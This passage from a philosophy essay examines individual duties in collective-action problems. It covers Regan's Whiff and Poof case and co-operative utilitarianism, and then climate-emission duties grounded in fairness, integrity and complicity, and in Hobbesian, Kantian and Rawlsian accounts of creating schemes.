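Hooker assesses codes by assuming that about 90 per cent of people accept them, rather than everyone, so that the best code will include rules for dealing with people who ignore it. Michael Ridge objects that any such figure is arbitrary and proposes assessing rules at every level of acceptance. In *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, Hooker and Fletcher compare the two approaches, particularly for rules about doing good for others.

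In the threshold version of the ten-actor example, how well the rule "take the safety measure" does depends on which levels of compliance are counted. At 90 per cent compliance, nine of the ten actors follow the rule, and the group gains 100 and gives up 54, for a net gain of 46. If all eleven levels from zero to ten followers count equally, the group loses 2.7 on average, which is worse than having no rule.

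But neither calculation depends on how many actors are actually willing to take the measure. If only three are willing, the 90 per cent test implies that they should follow the rule, which wastes 18 between them. If eight are willing, the average over all levels implies that they should not follow it, and they forgo a net gain of 52. A better rule would be to take the measure only if at least seven others will, but this is no longer a mimicking duty, and conditional rules have their own problem.

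Hooker's other repair is a disaster clause. He thinks the best code would include a rule that requires people to prevent disasters, even if they must break other rules. A state facing invasion could therefore keep its weapons. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule consequentialism, disasters, demandingness and arbitrary distinctions*, asks whether the clause is vague and whether that matters. The clause clearly allows someone to break a promise to prevent a massacre but not to avoid a trivial loss, and many cases fall in between.

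Vagueness alone is not a serious defect, since most moral rules have unclear cases. A more serious problem is that the clause does not exempt an agent whose restraint would merely be useless. In the threshold version, losing 6 is not a disaster, so the agent would still have to make the sacrifice. Hooker could extend the clause to smaller losses, but if he extended it far enough, people would have to do whatever had the best results in each case, which is act consequentialism. Korsgaard sees the same danger in any appeal to "very bad" consequences, because if they can justify breaking a rule, it is hard to explain why slightly bad ones cannot.

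### Whiff and Poof

Act consequentialism has the opposite weakness. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, demonstrates it with two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each choose whether to push a button and cannot influence the other's choice. The table gives the value of each outcome for the world as a whole.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

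An act utilitarian should do whatever has the best results in the circumstances, and Whiff's circumstances include what Poof does. If Poof is not pushing, Whiff should not push either, because pushing alone would reduce the value of the outcome from 6 to 0. The same holds for Poof if Whiff is not pushing. So when neither pushes, each has done the best he can given the other's choice, but together they produce 6 when they could have produced 10 by both pushing. This can happen even if both care only about the good of the world.

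An act utilitarian might reply that both should obviously push. J. L. Mackie argued similarly that rational people of goodwill who understand such a situation will choose the best joint outcome. Regan agrees that pushing is the obvious choice, but argues that act utilitarianism doesn't make it obvious, because two agents who both fail to push have done everything the theory requires of them.

Suppose instead that each agent follows the rule that would be best if everyone followed it, which here is to push. If both push, they get 10, but if Poof does not, Whiff still pushes and the result is 0. This is naive mimicking, and in this case it loses a benefit of 6. Regan sees no reason for it unless Whiff's example might make Poof more co-operative in future.

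A rule that tells each agent to push if and only if the other pushes does not guarantee the better outcome, even if both obey it, because they also obey it when neither pushes. Regan also considers a pair of instructions under which Whiff matches Poof's choice and Poof pushes regardless. Both can obey only by pushing. The reverse pair, in which Poof matches Whiff and Whiff pushes regardless, is just as good. A theory that lets each agent follow either pair therefore allows Whiff to match Poof and Poof to match Whiff, and they can end up with 6 again if neither pushes. Regan finds this fault in a version of rule utilitarianism that Gerald Barnes proposed.

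Regan proves that the difficulty is general. He calls a theory adaptable if the agents who satisfy it, however many they are, together produce the best results they can given what everyone else does. No theory that is only about which acts to perform can be adaptable. In the table, an adaptable theory cannot require Whiff to push if Poof is not pushing, since that would produce 0. The same is true for Poof if Whiff is not pushing. So if neither pushes, both satisfy the theory, even though together they could have produced 10.

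### Finding out who is willing

Regan's solution is to include in the theory how agents reach their decisions. Under his co-operative utilitarianism, each agent should co-operate with whoever else is co-operating to produce the best results possible, given the behaviour of those who are not. Doing so involves five steps.

1. Be ready to do one's part in a joint effort.
2. Work out which other agents are willing to take part, understand the situation and have correctly identified the other willing agents.
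3. Work out how everyone else will behave, or how they would respond to attempts to influence them.
4. Find the best plan for the willing agents, given that behaviour.
5. Do one's part in that plan.

If Whiff and Poof are both willing to co-operate and recognise this, they push and produce 10. If Poof is unwilling, Whiff is in effect a group of one, whose best plan is not to push. This produces 6, whereas naive mimicking would produce 0. If two willing agents mistake each other for unwilling ones and neither pushes, they have failed at the second step. Co-operative utilitarianism therefore rules out the inferior outcome that act utilitarianism allows.

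Co-operation in this sense depends on motives and beliefs as well as behaviour. Suppose Poof is selfish and pushes only because he wrongly thinks it will benefit him. If Whiff pushes too, the outcome is still worth 10, but Poof has not co-operated, and so Whiff has not co-operated with him. Regan denies that co-operation requires an explicit agreement. It is enough that each is well intentioned, understands the situation and has no important false beliefs about the other.

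Roy Harrod had suggested something similar in 1936. He thought that before joining a useful practice that is not generally followed, a person should ask whether it would still do enough good if only conscientious people took part. Regan also quotes Colin Strang on a lifeboat that takes two people to launch. In Strang's example, a lone volunteer can only stand ready and wait, and he fulfills his duty by doing so.

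In the threshold version of the ten-actor example, if seven actors are willing, they would hold back and try to persuade an eighth. If eight are willing, they would all take the measure, and if all ten are, they would have to decide which eight should. Regan admits that having several equally good plans is a practical problem, and his theory requires the willing agents to check that they have chosen the same one.

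The theory also requires each agent to form correct beliefs about other people's beliefs, and agents may need to recheck these several times. Regan says that in practice people can use a simpler procedure, such as estimating how many people in similar positions are willing without identifying any of them. He also concedes that the procedure itself takes time and effort, which his definition of an adaptable theory ignores. He imagines a case in which Poof would become unwilling if Whiff believed him willing, and willing if Whiff believed the opposite. Whiff could then never have the correct belief that the theory requires. Such cases are rare and do little to weaken the basic idea.

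A more common difficulty is that Whiff may not know whether Poof is willing to co-operate, and co-operative utilitarianism requires him to be right about this. If he can only estimate the chance that Poof will push, pushing has the higher expected value when that chance is above 37.5 per cent, even if he thinks Poof is more likely not to push. But if he thinks the chance is only 10 per cent, the expected value of pushing is 1 and that of not pushing is 5.4.

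### Reasoning as a member of a group

Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Collective Moral Obligations*, also faults the usual way of reasoning about choices, which she calls "I-reasoning". An agent who reasons this way asks how best to respond to whatever the others do, and often gets only a conditional answer. In "we-reasoning", the agent first asks what the best outcome is that everyone could achieve together and then works out her own part in it. Whiff and Poof are playing what game theorists call a hi-lo game, in which two players do best by both choosing one option, less well by both choosing the other, and worst by choosing differently. The economist Michael Bacharach argued that people in such games regularly start by asking what "we" should do.

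In one of Schwenkenbecher's cases, two hikers find a third trapped under a fallen tree that neither can lift alone. If each reasons that she must help only if the other does, both can walk away without breaking any duty they recognise. If they use we-reasoning instead, each sees that the best option is for them to lift the tree together, so she goes to the tree or calls the other over. Schwenkenbecher thinks most people would feel they had to try to persuade a reluctant hiker, rather than treat her reluctance as fixed.

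In a larger, real case from 2014, a man was trapped between a train and the platform at a station in Perth, Australia, and dozens of commuters freed him by pushing the train until it tilted. Any one of them could have reasoned that the others would manage without her, or that there were too few people to succeed. If enough of them had reasoned this way, they would have left him there.

Schwenkenbecher's most direct argument for acting without knowing what a partner will do concerns two people in separate rooms who cannot communicate. Each has a red button, and if both press, they free a person trapped under a log. She thinks that each ought to press. This is surely right, but I-reasoning also supports pressing, because in her example it may help and cannot make things worse. If pressing one button alone would bring rocks down on the trapped person, each would have to ask how likely the other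 was to press, and the right choice would no longer be obvious.

Christopher Woodard, whom Schwenkenbecher draws on, makes the stronger claim that the goodness of a joint action can be a reason to do one's part even if no other member of the group is willing, provided that each of them could take part. Other people's willingness affects how strong the reason is. This comes close to a general defence of mimicking, but it is hard to apply once the other hiker has left for good. The remaining hiker may have excellent reasons to try the tree in case she can move it, to run for help or to stay with the trapped man, but the fact that lifting would have been her half of a rescue seems to add nothing to those reasons.

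Schwenkenbecher herself is more cautious. She defends only "pro tanto" obligations, which count in favour of an act but can be outweighed by other considerations. Whether a commuter must actually push depends partly on what she knows about the others' willingness. Schwenkenbecher also ties obligations to the evidence a conscientious person would have, and infers that people should look for signs that others are willing and signal their own willingness. She offers no simple test for when to switch from one kind of reasoning to the other. Joint action is the default in familiar tasks such as helping to lift a pram into a bus, but she thinks people sometimes need positive evidence that others will co-operate.

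### Absent partners

The strict version of Kant's ethics and the simple rule of doing one's part in the best pattern both support acting as if others were cooperating when they are not. The disarmament case and the outcome of 0 in Regan's table are good reasons to reject both. Hooker's theory still supports acting this way when the sacrifice is useless but not disastrous, which is hard to justify in a theory that values rules for their results. Woodard's reason for acting alone, if it exists, is too weak to justify a large sacrifice.

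When partners are undecided, however, an agent who treats them as absent may bring about the failure she expects, as the two hikers would if each waited for the other. Regan and Schwenkenbecher have good grounds for requiring her to be ready to act, and for wanting her to find out whether others are ready too. Finding out usually means talking to them, which is the beginning of a promotional duty. In the additive version, an actor has a reason to take the measure even if nobody else will, but that reason does not depend on pretending that others are taking part.

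## Do fairness, integrity or complicity require restraint anyway?

An agent might owe restraint for reasons that do not depend on the effects of that restraint or on what would happen if everyone did the same. *Climate Change and Individual Duties*, a review of the climate debate, covers arguments from fairness and integrity. Another argument appeals to complicity in the harm that a group does.

To compare how much these arguments demand, suppose Anna emits 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A fair and effective scheme would limit everyone to 2 tonnes and supply the buses and clean electricity that make 2 tonnes enough for a decent life. Without them, Anna needs 6 tonnes. A full mimicking duty would still require her to cut to 2 tonnes.

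### Taking more than a fair share

Anna cannot free ride on a scheme that does not exist, so if her emissions are unfair, there must be some other reason.

In *Reply to my Critics*, Baatz argues that each person may claim a fair share of the atmosphere's limited capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. On his view, a person's emissions are wrong if she exceeds her fair share and also contributes to a harmful activity. It would be wrong to cook or heat a home if contributing were enough, since every tonne emitted today adds to climate change. And if exceeding one's share were enough, doing so would be wrong even when other people voluntarily emitted so little that the total did no harm.

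Baatz holds that an agent can contribute to a harm without making a difference to whether it happens. In an example he takes from Sabine Hohl, three factories can each release two units of poison into a river, and four units are enough to poison it. If all three do so, no single factory makes a difference, because the other two would have poisoned the river anyway. Each still contributes, on his account, because its release combined with one other factory's would have been enough, while neither would have been enough alone. He infers that each factory has a moral reason to cut back.

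It is unclear how strong that reason is. If two of the factories will certainly keep polluting, the third could install expensive filters without saving any fish. Baatz notes that climate change differs from the river in this respect. But if restraint can make a difference there, its expected effects already count in its favour.

A free rider wrongs the people who contribute, but the claim about shares adds that someone who overuses the atmosphere wrongs the people who need it. Baatz quotes Henry Shue's remark that such a person "uses up what others need". If governments later impose a cap, past overuse will have made it tighter, so some people will receive smaller entitlements than they otherwise would. This complaint does not depend on an existing scheme, just as a traveller in a desert can object that a companion has drunk most of the water even if they had no rule about sharing it. Baatz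 adds that people need some idea of fair shares to judge whether a proposed scheme is fair.

On his account, Anna's fair share of emissions includes whatever she needs for a decent life in her actual circumstances, so she must cut from 10 tonnes to 6, not to the 2 tonnes the scheme would allow. Fair shares vary with circumstances because, for example, giving up a car is easier for a single person in a city than for a rural family.

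In response to an earlier version of the argument, Duus-Otterström objected that the victims' interest in staying alive seems to outweigh the emitters' interest in a comfortable life. Baatz replies that nobody has to give up a decent life even to save someone else's, and that to emit is to contribute to something billions of people do, not to kill. The comparison with rescue is unconvincing, because Anna, unlike an ordinary rescuer, has helped to cause the danger. Baatz is more convincing when he says that wealthy people could often work, travel and see their friends with fewer emissions, though with some inconvenience.

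Stijn Neuteleers argues that duties to support and obey institutions are clearer than a duty to keep within a fair share of emissions, because that share is so hard to specify. Baatz answers that it is just as hard to say how much campaigning a person owes. He thinks people have a duty to campaign and a duty to keep to their fair share, and that the second lapses only once institutions limit total emissions.

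### Joining an effort that already exists

In *Climate harms*, Cullity (2019) bases a duty on fairness towards people who are already acting. He argues that a person who could join a group in doing something worthwhile has a moral reason to do so, whether or not her contribution makes a difference. For example, if her friends leave a café to help people hurt in an accident and she sees no reason to go with them, she makes a moral mistake. She need not join every such effort, but she must be able to show that she is not unfairly making an exception of herself.

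This reason exists only while the group is acting. Cullity imagines a group of friends who ought to make a film they have often talked about. If they are not making it, none of them has a reason to take a camera to the studio and start filming alone. He therefore agrees with Johnson that fairness gives no one a reason to do their share of a global effort that is not under way.

But Cullity denies that people owe only political support in the meantime. A defender of the view he rejects might point to Londoners who burned coal before the Clean Air Act of 1956, which came four years after a smog that caused an estimated 12,000 extra deaths. Perhaps they owed support for the Act but did not have to go without a fire. Cullity argues that people must still justify the harm their own actions risk, and that some collective efforts against climate change already exist, such as carbon offsetting, in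 which people pay to reduce emissions elsewhere by as much as they emit.

Cullity calculates that a typical high emitter's lifetime emissions have an expected harm of at least a quarter of a death and 290 other serious effects, spread over a thousand years. Someone halfway through life could offset all their lifetime emissions for about $500 a year. He is not sure that these figures alone create a duty, because governments and many others share the responsibility for any harm. But if 400,000 people offset their emissions, together they spend $8 billion and can expect to prevent 100,000 deaths. That is clearly worth doing, and he thinks most well-off people have no good excuse for not joining.

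Anna might object that $500 a year for the rest of her life is a lot to pay for preventing a quarter of a death. Cullity rejects this way of dividing a joint achievement. If twenty people can save a man from a burning building by acting together, each must try as hard as a lone rescuer would have to, not one-twentieth as hard. Likewise, he argues, if $500 a year is not too much to ask of one person who could prevent 100,000 deaths alone, it is not too much to ask of each member of a group that prevents them together.

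The comparison works best if the rescue needs all twenty people, but the other offsetters will prevent almost all of those deaths whether or not Anna joins them. Her money prevents the same quarter of a death that it would if she were the only offsetter, and Cullity sees no compelling case for offsetting alone. The difference when others offset is that they bear a cost she avoids. That may be unfair, but as Cullity says, there are more worthwhile efforts than anyone can join, and it is not obvious why she must choose this one.

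The charge of unfairness is stronger when those who don't take the safety measure benefit from others taking it. In the additive version of the ten-actor example, if three actors take the measure, each of them loses 3 and each of the other seven gains 3. The seven are free riding on the three volunteers, even though no scheme exists. In the threshold version, three volunteers are not doing anything worthwhile for others to join unless five more actors are about to join them.

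By Cullity's argument, Anna should offset all 10 tonnes, which is more than the scheme would demand, although she could go on driving and flying. The amount depends on what the offsetters do, because fairness requires people to join on the same terms as the other participants. If Anna's neighbours had each agreed to cut one tonne, fairness to them would require about one tonne from her. Cullity also assumes that some offsets reduce emissions, and concedes that his argument fails if none do. Placani thinks that offsets that work could fulfil the duty not to harm, but doubts that those now on sale do work.

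### Hourdequin and Johnson on integrity

Marion Hourdequin's 2010 argument from integrity concerns consistency within a person's own life and starts from the political duty that Johnson and Sinnott-Armstrong both accept. Hedberg (2018) explains in *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions* that Hourdequin takes integrity to mean making certain commitments central to one's identity and fitting them together so that they do not conflict. Someone with integrity who is committed to stopping climate change will therefore act on that commitment at home as well as in politics, and will generally avoid frivolous emissions. Otherwise, other people may doubt her sincerity.

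Hourdequin also drew on Confucian ethics to challenge the sharp contrast between individual and collective action. In the interview *Environmental Ethics and Confucius*, she tells Marshall that an action always takes place among other people, expresses values to them and helps to shape their society.

Johnson rejected a duty of unilateral restraint in 2003. In *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué*, his response to Hourdequin, Johnson (2011) conceded that people are obliged to reduce their own emissions, but denied that they must cut to the level that would be sustainable if everyone else did the same. He argued that they owe only limited reductions, in the service of their primary obligation to organise and accept collective schemes. Such schemes, he argued, ensure that everyone cuts back and that benefits are proportional to sacrifices. He would agree with Hourdequin only if she recognised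 a fundamental difference between a duty to avoid individually harmful actions and a duty in a tragedy of the commons.

Hourdequin (2011) replied to Johnson in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility*. She confirmed that they both accepted some obligation to cut personal emissions, and said they disagreed about how effectively such cuts spur wider change. Johnson worried that attention to personal cuts would distract people from securing agreements. Hourdequin argued that people who restrain themselves communicate something to others and can make a collective problem easier to solve. People solve these problems much more readily when they are disposed to cooperate and trust others to reciprocate, so she concluded that societies need norms of restraint and that people should follow them.

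Both philosophers therefore think Anna must cut her emissions somewhat, but they disagree about how much and why. On Johnson's view, the amount depends on what organising requires. If her neighbours would take her seriously once she had cut from 10 tonnes to 8, she would not have to go further. If nobody cared what she emitted, she would no longer have this reason to cut.

Hourdequin's norms apply to Anna even when Anna is not organising anything. Hourdequin's idea of integrity can also support acts that change very little, such as resigning from a committee whose work one opposes. But she does not insist on 2 tonnes either, and in conversation with Marshall she warns against using integrity as a "cudgel" against people who drive a sick child home from school or occasionally fly to see their parents. Evidence about how far one person's restraint influences others would settle much of this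 disagreement, but not all of it.

### How much can integrity support?

Hedberg defends a version of the argument that needs only a modest idea of integrity, namely that people should hold on to their convictions, stand by them under pressure and act consistently with them. He reasons that since people have a duty to work towards a political solution and ought to live with integrity, they also have a duty to cut their own emissions, unless they are already doing all that one could reasonably expect of them. This exception makes restraint optional for an activist who puts all her energy into campaigning and would achieve less if she also had to watch her own emissions.

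A political commitment probably does not always carry over into private life in this way. Someone who campaigns for higher taxes is not a hypocrite if she sends the treasury no extra money in the meantime, because she believes that everyone should pay more, not that she should pay more alone. A campaigner for a carbon tax could say the same about her car. One of Hedberg's examples of hypocrisy is a plantation owner who called for the abolition of slavery while keeping slaves. He could not offer this defence, because he was wronging people himself. To tell whether Anna is more like the tax campaigner or the plantation owner, one must already know whether her emissions are wrong before any scheme exists.

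Hedberg recognises part of this problem. An atheist does not lack integrity by not praying for a solution to climate change, because she does not believe prayer would help. The integrity argument would fail in the same way if personal cuts did nothing to help. He replies that cuts make political action more effective by modelling the change campaigners want. But this makes restraint a means of promoting a scheme, as it is for Johnson.

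The answer also fits poorly with an example that Hedberg borrows from Thomas Hill. An old woman in Nazi Germany protests against the persecution of Jews although she has no hope of influencing anyone. If her protest shows integrity, integrity does not always depend on results. She presumably thinks it would be wrong to stay silent, and an emitter who thought it wrong to add to climate change would have a similar reason to cut back. Integrity gives people a reason to act on such a conviction, but it does not show that they ought to have it.

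Hedberg proposes that everyone should try to do "a little bit more" than they do now, rather than cut a fixed amount. He treats carbon neutrality as an ideal that some people will never reach. Anna might cut a tonne this year and another later. She could still fly to see her family if she valued that enough, but she would have to cut emissions that serve nothing she values.

Hedberg also suggests running the argument in reverse, starting from people's belief in greener habits and arguing that integrity commits them to political action, which he considers more important. He would start with that belief because it is more common than consistent action. In a 2010 American survey, 76 per cent of respondents said it was important to walk or cycle instead of driving, though few of them regularly did so. By 2012, only about 16 per cent of Americans belonged to the group that researchers called "Alarmed",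 who saw climate change as an urgent threat and consistently tried to act on it.

### Leaving the group that does the harm

Placani's argument from complicity accepts Cripps's claim that unorganised emitters are collectively responsible for climate change. It then proceeds as follows.

1. An unorganised crowd is not an agent. It cannot act or respond to moral reasons, so any duty to stop the harm must fall on its members.
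2. The harm comes from what the members do. Once a member knows this, or should know it, the duty not to cause foreseeable and avoidable harm requires her to stop contributing as far as she reasonably can.
3. This duty is more stringent than a duty to organise other people.
4. Her primary duty is therefore to leave the group, mainly by cutting her emissions.

According to Placani, Cripps artificially separates emitters from the harm, as if the group were doing the harm and the individual emitters were not. Placani thinks the size of the crowd is irrelevant, because in the subway strap example each extra person stands in the same relation to the victim as the first ten did.

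Cripps's promotional duty falls on individuals, as the duty of restraint does, so the point that a crowd is not an agent does not favour restraint over organising. Being partly responsible for a harm is also a reason to do more than stop contributing to it. Someone who has helped to start a fire should stop feeding it, but she also has a stronger duty than a passer-by to call for help. Placani's ranking therefore depends on the claim that the duty not to take part in harm is more stringent than the promotional duty. That claim is plausible when the promotional duty is only a duty to do some good, but Cripps's is partly a duty to prevent harm that one has helped to cause.

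Complicity comes closer than fairness or integrity to supporting the full amount of restraint. By Cripps's test of membership, Anna leaves the harming group only when she has cut her emissions to 2 tonnes, or as close to that as she can without sacrificing fundamental interests. Johnson refused to require a cut this large even in 2011.

In practice Placani asks for less at first. She uses Shue's distinction between subsistence emissions, which people need to secure basic rights, and luxury emissions, such as those from private jets. She thinks people should give up clear luxuries now and cut further as clean alternatives become cheaper. She leaves open how to treat emissions that people need for a decent life but not for survival, so Anna's limit could be from 2 to 6 tonnes.

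The complicity argument was an alternative to asking what would happen if everyone did the same, but it relies on that question to determine when a person has left the group. At 2 tonnes Anna would still be adding to a total that harms people, and so would still be contributing in the ordinary sense. She counts as having left only because no harm would occur if everyone emitted as little as she does. Without that question, the argument would need a theory of fair shares, like Baatz's, to determine when a person has done enough.

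### Why Cripps still puts promotion first

Cripps examines arguments from individual harm, fairness, Kantian ethics and virtue for giving priority to cutting one's own emissions. She concludes that arguments for mimicking either fail altogether or do not show that it is an agent's primary or only duty. She does not deny that people should often cut their emissions, but thinks that where cuts are appropriate, they are usually a means of promoting a scheme or helping victims directly.

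Cripps's case for promotion rests on effectiveness, efficiency and fairness. Individuals can cut emissions separately, but they cannot contribute to a global fund to help poor countries adapt to climate change if nobody has set one up. She argues that organised action is often more efficient and fairer even where separate efforts could add up to enough. In her view, people who share a duty owe one another both fairness and efficiency. On this view, fairness is a reason to create a scheme, because a few people who cut back alone leave the burden as unevenly spread as before.

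Most defenders of restraint could accept this ranking. Johnson and Hedberg put political action first, and Baatz argues for a duty to keep to a fair share in addition to the duty to promote institutions. Of the philosophers discussed here, only Placani argues that restraint is primary.

Restraint and campaigning often do not conflict, and some cuts leave a person better able to campaign. Setting the air conditioning to 75 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 72, one of Hedberg's examples, saves money that Anna could give to a campaign. A conflict is more likely when campaigning causes emissions, as in Cripps's example of the flight to a summit. If Anna could easily stay at home, Placani's ranking implies that she should. Cripps's ranking allows her to go, provided that her presence is likely to do enough good. Cripps seems right, but this reason excuses only emissions that help the campaign, so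 it may excuse very little of the 4 tonnes that Anna emits beyond what she needs for a decent life.

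## Where would a duty to create the scheme come from?

Most of the philosophers discussed so far accept a promotional duty but disagree about where it comes from. Johnson derives it from a general duty to promote the common good, which falls on everyone and leaves each person to decide how much to do. On other accounts, the duty applies to fewer people and is more demanding. These differences matter most for people who did nothing to cause the harm and those who have few willing partners.

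### Leaving the state of nature

Thomas Hobbes gave an early answer in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that people without a government live in a state of war, and that they could use reason to find rules for ending it, which he called laws of nature. The first two, in the chapter *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, are that each person should seek peace as far as he has any hope of it, and that he should give up his right to do as he pleases if others will give up theirs.

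In the next chapter, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes explains that these laws always bind a person's intentions, so each person must want everyone to follow them and sincerely try to bring that about. But they bind a person's conduct only where he can rely on others to follow them too. Someone who kept every promise among people who kept none would make himself their prey. For the same reason, Hobbes thinks an agreement based on mutual trust is void while either side has reason to fear that the other will not keep it.

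Hobbes therefore rejects a general mimicking duty, but he does not let people simply wait. Several of his laws govern how people make an agreement. Nobody may keep a right for himself that he would not grant to everyone else, the parties must give mediators safe passage, and they must submit their disputes to an arbitrator who gains nothing from either side's victory. He also excuses people from acting alone on the ground that doing so could ruin them. This excuse clearly covers a state that would disarm beside a hostile neighbour, but it less clearly covers an actor in the additive version of the ten-actor example, who would lose 5 by taking the safety measure alone.

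The main limitation of Hobbes's laws is that they serve self-preservation, so they give people on Cripps's bridge no reason to seek a scheme that would protect only the children below.

Immanuel Kant also held that people must leave the state of nature, but he based the duty on freedom instead of safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* explains that he thought every rational being has an innate right to freedom and a duty to secure it by entering a civil condition, or life under common laws. *Three Defects in the State of Nature* (Ripstein 2009) explains why Kant thought even well-meaning people need such laws. Without them, nobody has the authority to impose new obligations on others, nobody has assurance that others will respect his rights, and each person is the judge in his own disputes. A legislature provides the authority, an executive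 provides the assurance, and a court judges the disputes.

Hardin's herders lack all of these. A herder who decides that ten animals each would be fair cannot bind his neighbours to that number, and if they disagree about whether lambs count, nobody can settle the matter. So the herders would have a Kantian reason to create a scheme even if they were all honest and willing to limit their herds.

Kant's version of the duty is unusually strict because he allowed people to force those they cannot avoid living beside to join them under common laws. Some scholars doubt that the duty can be enforced in this way. The chapter *Morality, Right, and Responsibility* (2026) argues that the duties to set up and maintain a state make sense only as ethical duties, which for Kant are duties that others cannot force a person to fulfil. This view fits the fact that there would be no court to enforce a duty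 to create the first one.

It is also unclear how much of Kant's argument carries over to a climate treaty. Most emitters already live under common laws, but there is no such arrangement between states. Kant thought states were in a state of nature with one another, but he denied that they may force each other out of it, since each already has its own legal order. A Kantian duty to create a treaty would therefore lack the enforceability that made the original duty so strict.

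### Rawls's natural duty of justice

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argues that everyone has a natural duty of justice. He calls it "natural" because people have it whatever they have promised or joined. It requires them to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, and to help establish just arrangements that do not yet exist, at least when they can do so without too great a burden on themselves. Rawls thought people would choose this duty if they had to agree on principles without knowing their own place in society.

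Rawls's cost limit applies only to the duty to establish new arrangements. A citizen of a just state may have to pay heavy taxes, but if the state did not exist, she could refuse to spend the same amount trying to create it. Rawls does not say how much cost is too much. But only the duty to comply is limited to institutions that "apply to us", so the duty to establish just arrangements could extend to people in other countries.

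### Does the duty shrink as the world gets worse?

Valentini (2021) argues in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances* that Rawls's natural duty of justice is weakest where it seems most needed. The more unjust the world is because people fail to do their part, the less the duty demands of each of them.

She starts from the view that distributive justice, which in her discussion means ending severe poverty, is a task for institutions, because no individual can decide what millions of other people do. Individuals instead owe a fair share of the work of reforming institutions or building new ones. She asks what happens to that share when others do not do theirs.

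Suppose 30 per cent of a country's citizens do nothing for a reform that would help the poor, and the other 70 per cent could still achieve it if each did a little more than a fair share. Valentini denies that justice requires the extra effort, because a duty of justice is one that somebody has the standing to demand we fulfil. The poor can demand a fair share from every citizen, but citizens who do their share don't wrong the poor by doing no more. Justice requires more only if something gives the poor a claim to it, such as a contract or a civic role that includes covering for others.

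Now suppose 70 per cent do nothing. John, a shopkeeper, would have to postpone refurbishing his shop to support the reform, and he can be virtually certain that it will fail. Valentini thinks justice requires nothing of him, because demanding his share would be inefficient and unfair.

Where no capable institution exists, there may be nobody to blame. In one of Valentini's cases, a boulder traps a couple in a cave. The tourists picnicking outside could easily move it together, but none of them is willing to help, and they all know this. By the time a rescue team arrives hours later, the couple have suffered brain damage. Valentini concludes that no tourist had a duty to push, since pushing alone would have been useless and possibly harmful. The tourists are bad people, but they have breached no duty, like a man who would let a child drown but never meets a drowning child.

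Valentini argues that the duty comes mostly from beneficence, which requires us to help people in need when this is not too burdensome. Beneficence can require the 70 per cent to make the extra effort. But it is less stringent than justice, so the poor cannot demand this help and should be grateful when they receive it. She applies the same reasoning to states. If Denmark fails to do its share in building just global institutions and the United States could make up the difference, beneficence may require the United States to do so, but the poor's complaint is against Denmark.

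She also limits John's excuse. It holds only if failure is foreseeable with a high degree of certainty. Except where it is clearly pointless, people must also signal that they are ready to do their share, because otherwise each may wrongly think the others are unwilling. Collins (2019) likewise defends a duty to signal one's willingness to coordinate. People who are partly responsible for an injustice may have to campaign against it even without hope of success, if that is the most credible way to express regret. Someone who is excused from a duty of justice also has more left to give elsewhere. If John had paid for the reform, he might not have been able to spare more than £200 for Oxfam, but now he can.

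These limits greatly weaken the objection. Valentini's excuse requires near certainty, and people are more often pessimistic than nearly certain. The value of trying also depends on how much is at stake. In the threshold version of the ten-actor example, when each of the others acts with probability 0.4, the expected return from taking the measure is less than the 6 an actor gives up to take it. But if the total benefit were 1,000 instead of 100, the expected return would be about 21. So a very serious injustice can leave people with a demanding duty even when most others are unwilling to act.

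The objection also assumes that other people's unwillingness is fixed, but changing it is a large part of a promotional duty. Most of Parliament did not support the twelve men who founded a committee against the British slave trade in 1787, yet Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. One success does not show that such campaigns usually work, but it does show that a lack of supporters now is weak evidence that a campaign must fail. Even the tourists knew only that nobody was disposed to help, not what would happen if one of them asked the others to.

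When Valentini is right that a reform cannot succeed, beneficence does not restore the duty to promote it. Funding a doomed reform is as pointless for John out of beneficence as out of justice, which is why she says he should give to Oxfam instead. In her moderate case, beneficence can support a duty to promote reform, but in her severe case it supports a duty to help directly instead.

### Taking precautions against a shared harm

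Valentini's claim about gratitude is plausible when the helper had no part in causing the need, but much less plausible in the bridge case. The children in the water would owe no thanks to someone in the crowd for organising an exit, since she was helping to endanger them.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, Kahn bases a promotional duty on this difference. She accepts Johnson's duty to promote the common good but adds a negative duty, which is a duty not to harm people, as opposed to a positive duty to help them. Even someone who denies that we owe strangers any help can accept a negative duty.

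Kahn calls a harm essentially aggregative if no single contribution would have caused it without the others. Her main example is an overgrazed pasture. One sheep may not damage the grass, and may even improve it. No herder intends to ruin the pasture or does anything unusual, so it is hard to single one out as responsible. As a group, the herders have no organisation or common aim. Yet people caused the harm, and Kahn thinks it would be wrong to treat it as mere bad luck.

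She does not conclude that nobody may contribute. A ban on contributing could paralyse people, because many ordinary activities add a little to some large harm. Some of these activities also do good, such as buying goods made in poor countries. The herders in her example have no other income, and they could be sure of not contributing only by removing all their animals, which would leave them as badly off as losing the pasture.

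Kahn requires reasonable precautions. People may put on a fireworks display, but they must first do what they reasonably can to keep spectators safe. The herders may graze their sheep, but they must try to establish an agreement that protects the pasture. She thinks this is a better precaution than cutting back alone, because separate cuts protect the pasture only if nearly everyone makes them, whereas a critical mass of herders can set up an agreement and a way to enforce it. An agreement also settles how much of the pasture each herder may use. Without one, a herder would have to work out whether a neighbour with more children, or with no other trade, should have more sheep.

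How much effort is reasonable depends on how serious and likely the harm is, how burdensome the effort is, and how likely it is to succeed. A parent with young children may be required to do less than a neighbour without any. But Kahn thinks that contributors must generally do more than bystanders, and that their efforts must address the harm they contribute to. Kahn's herder therefore cannot discharge her duty by campaigning for a hospital, whereas Johnson's campaigner could turn to some other good cause.

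The comparison with fireworks is imperfect because the organiser of a display can put up a fence herself, while a herder cannot produce an agreement alone. If the herders are many and apathetic, her efforts probably won't change the risk. Kahn replies by appealing to Woodard's reason for doing one's part alone and to Kagan's argument about small chances. Kagan's argument is the better support, but it makes the size of the chance matter again. A negative duty makes it harder to refuse a precaution because it is burdensome, but doesn't make a hopeless precaution useful.

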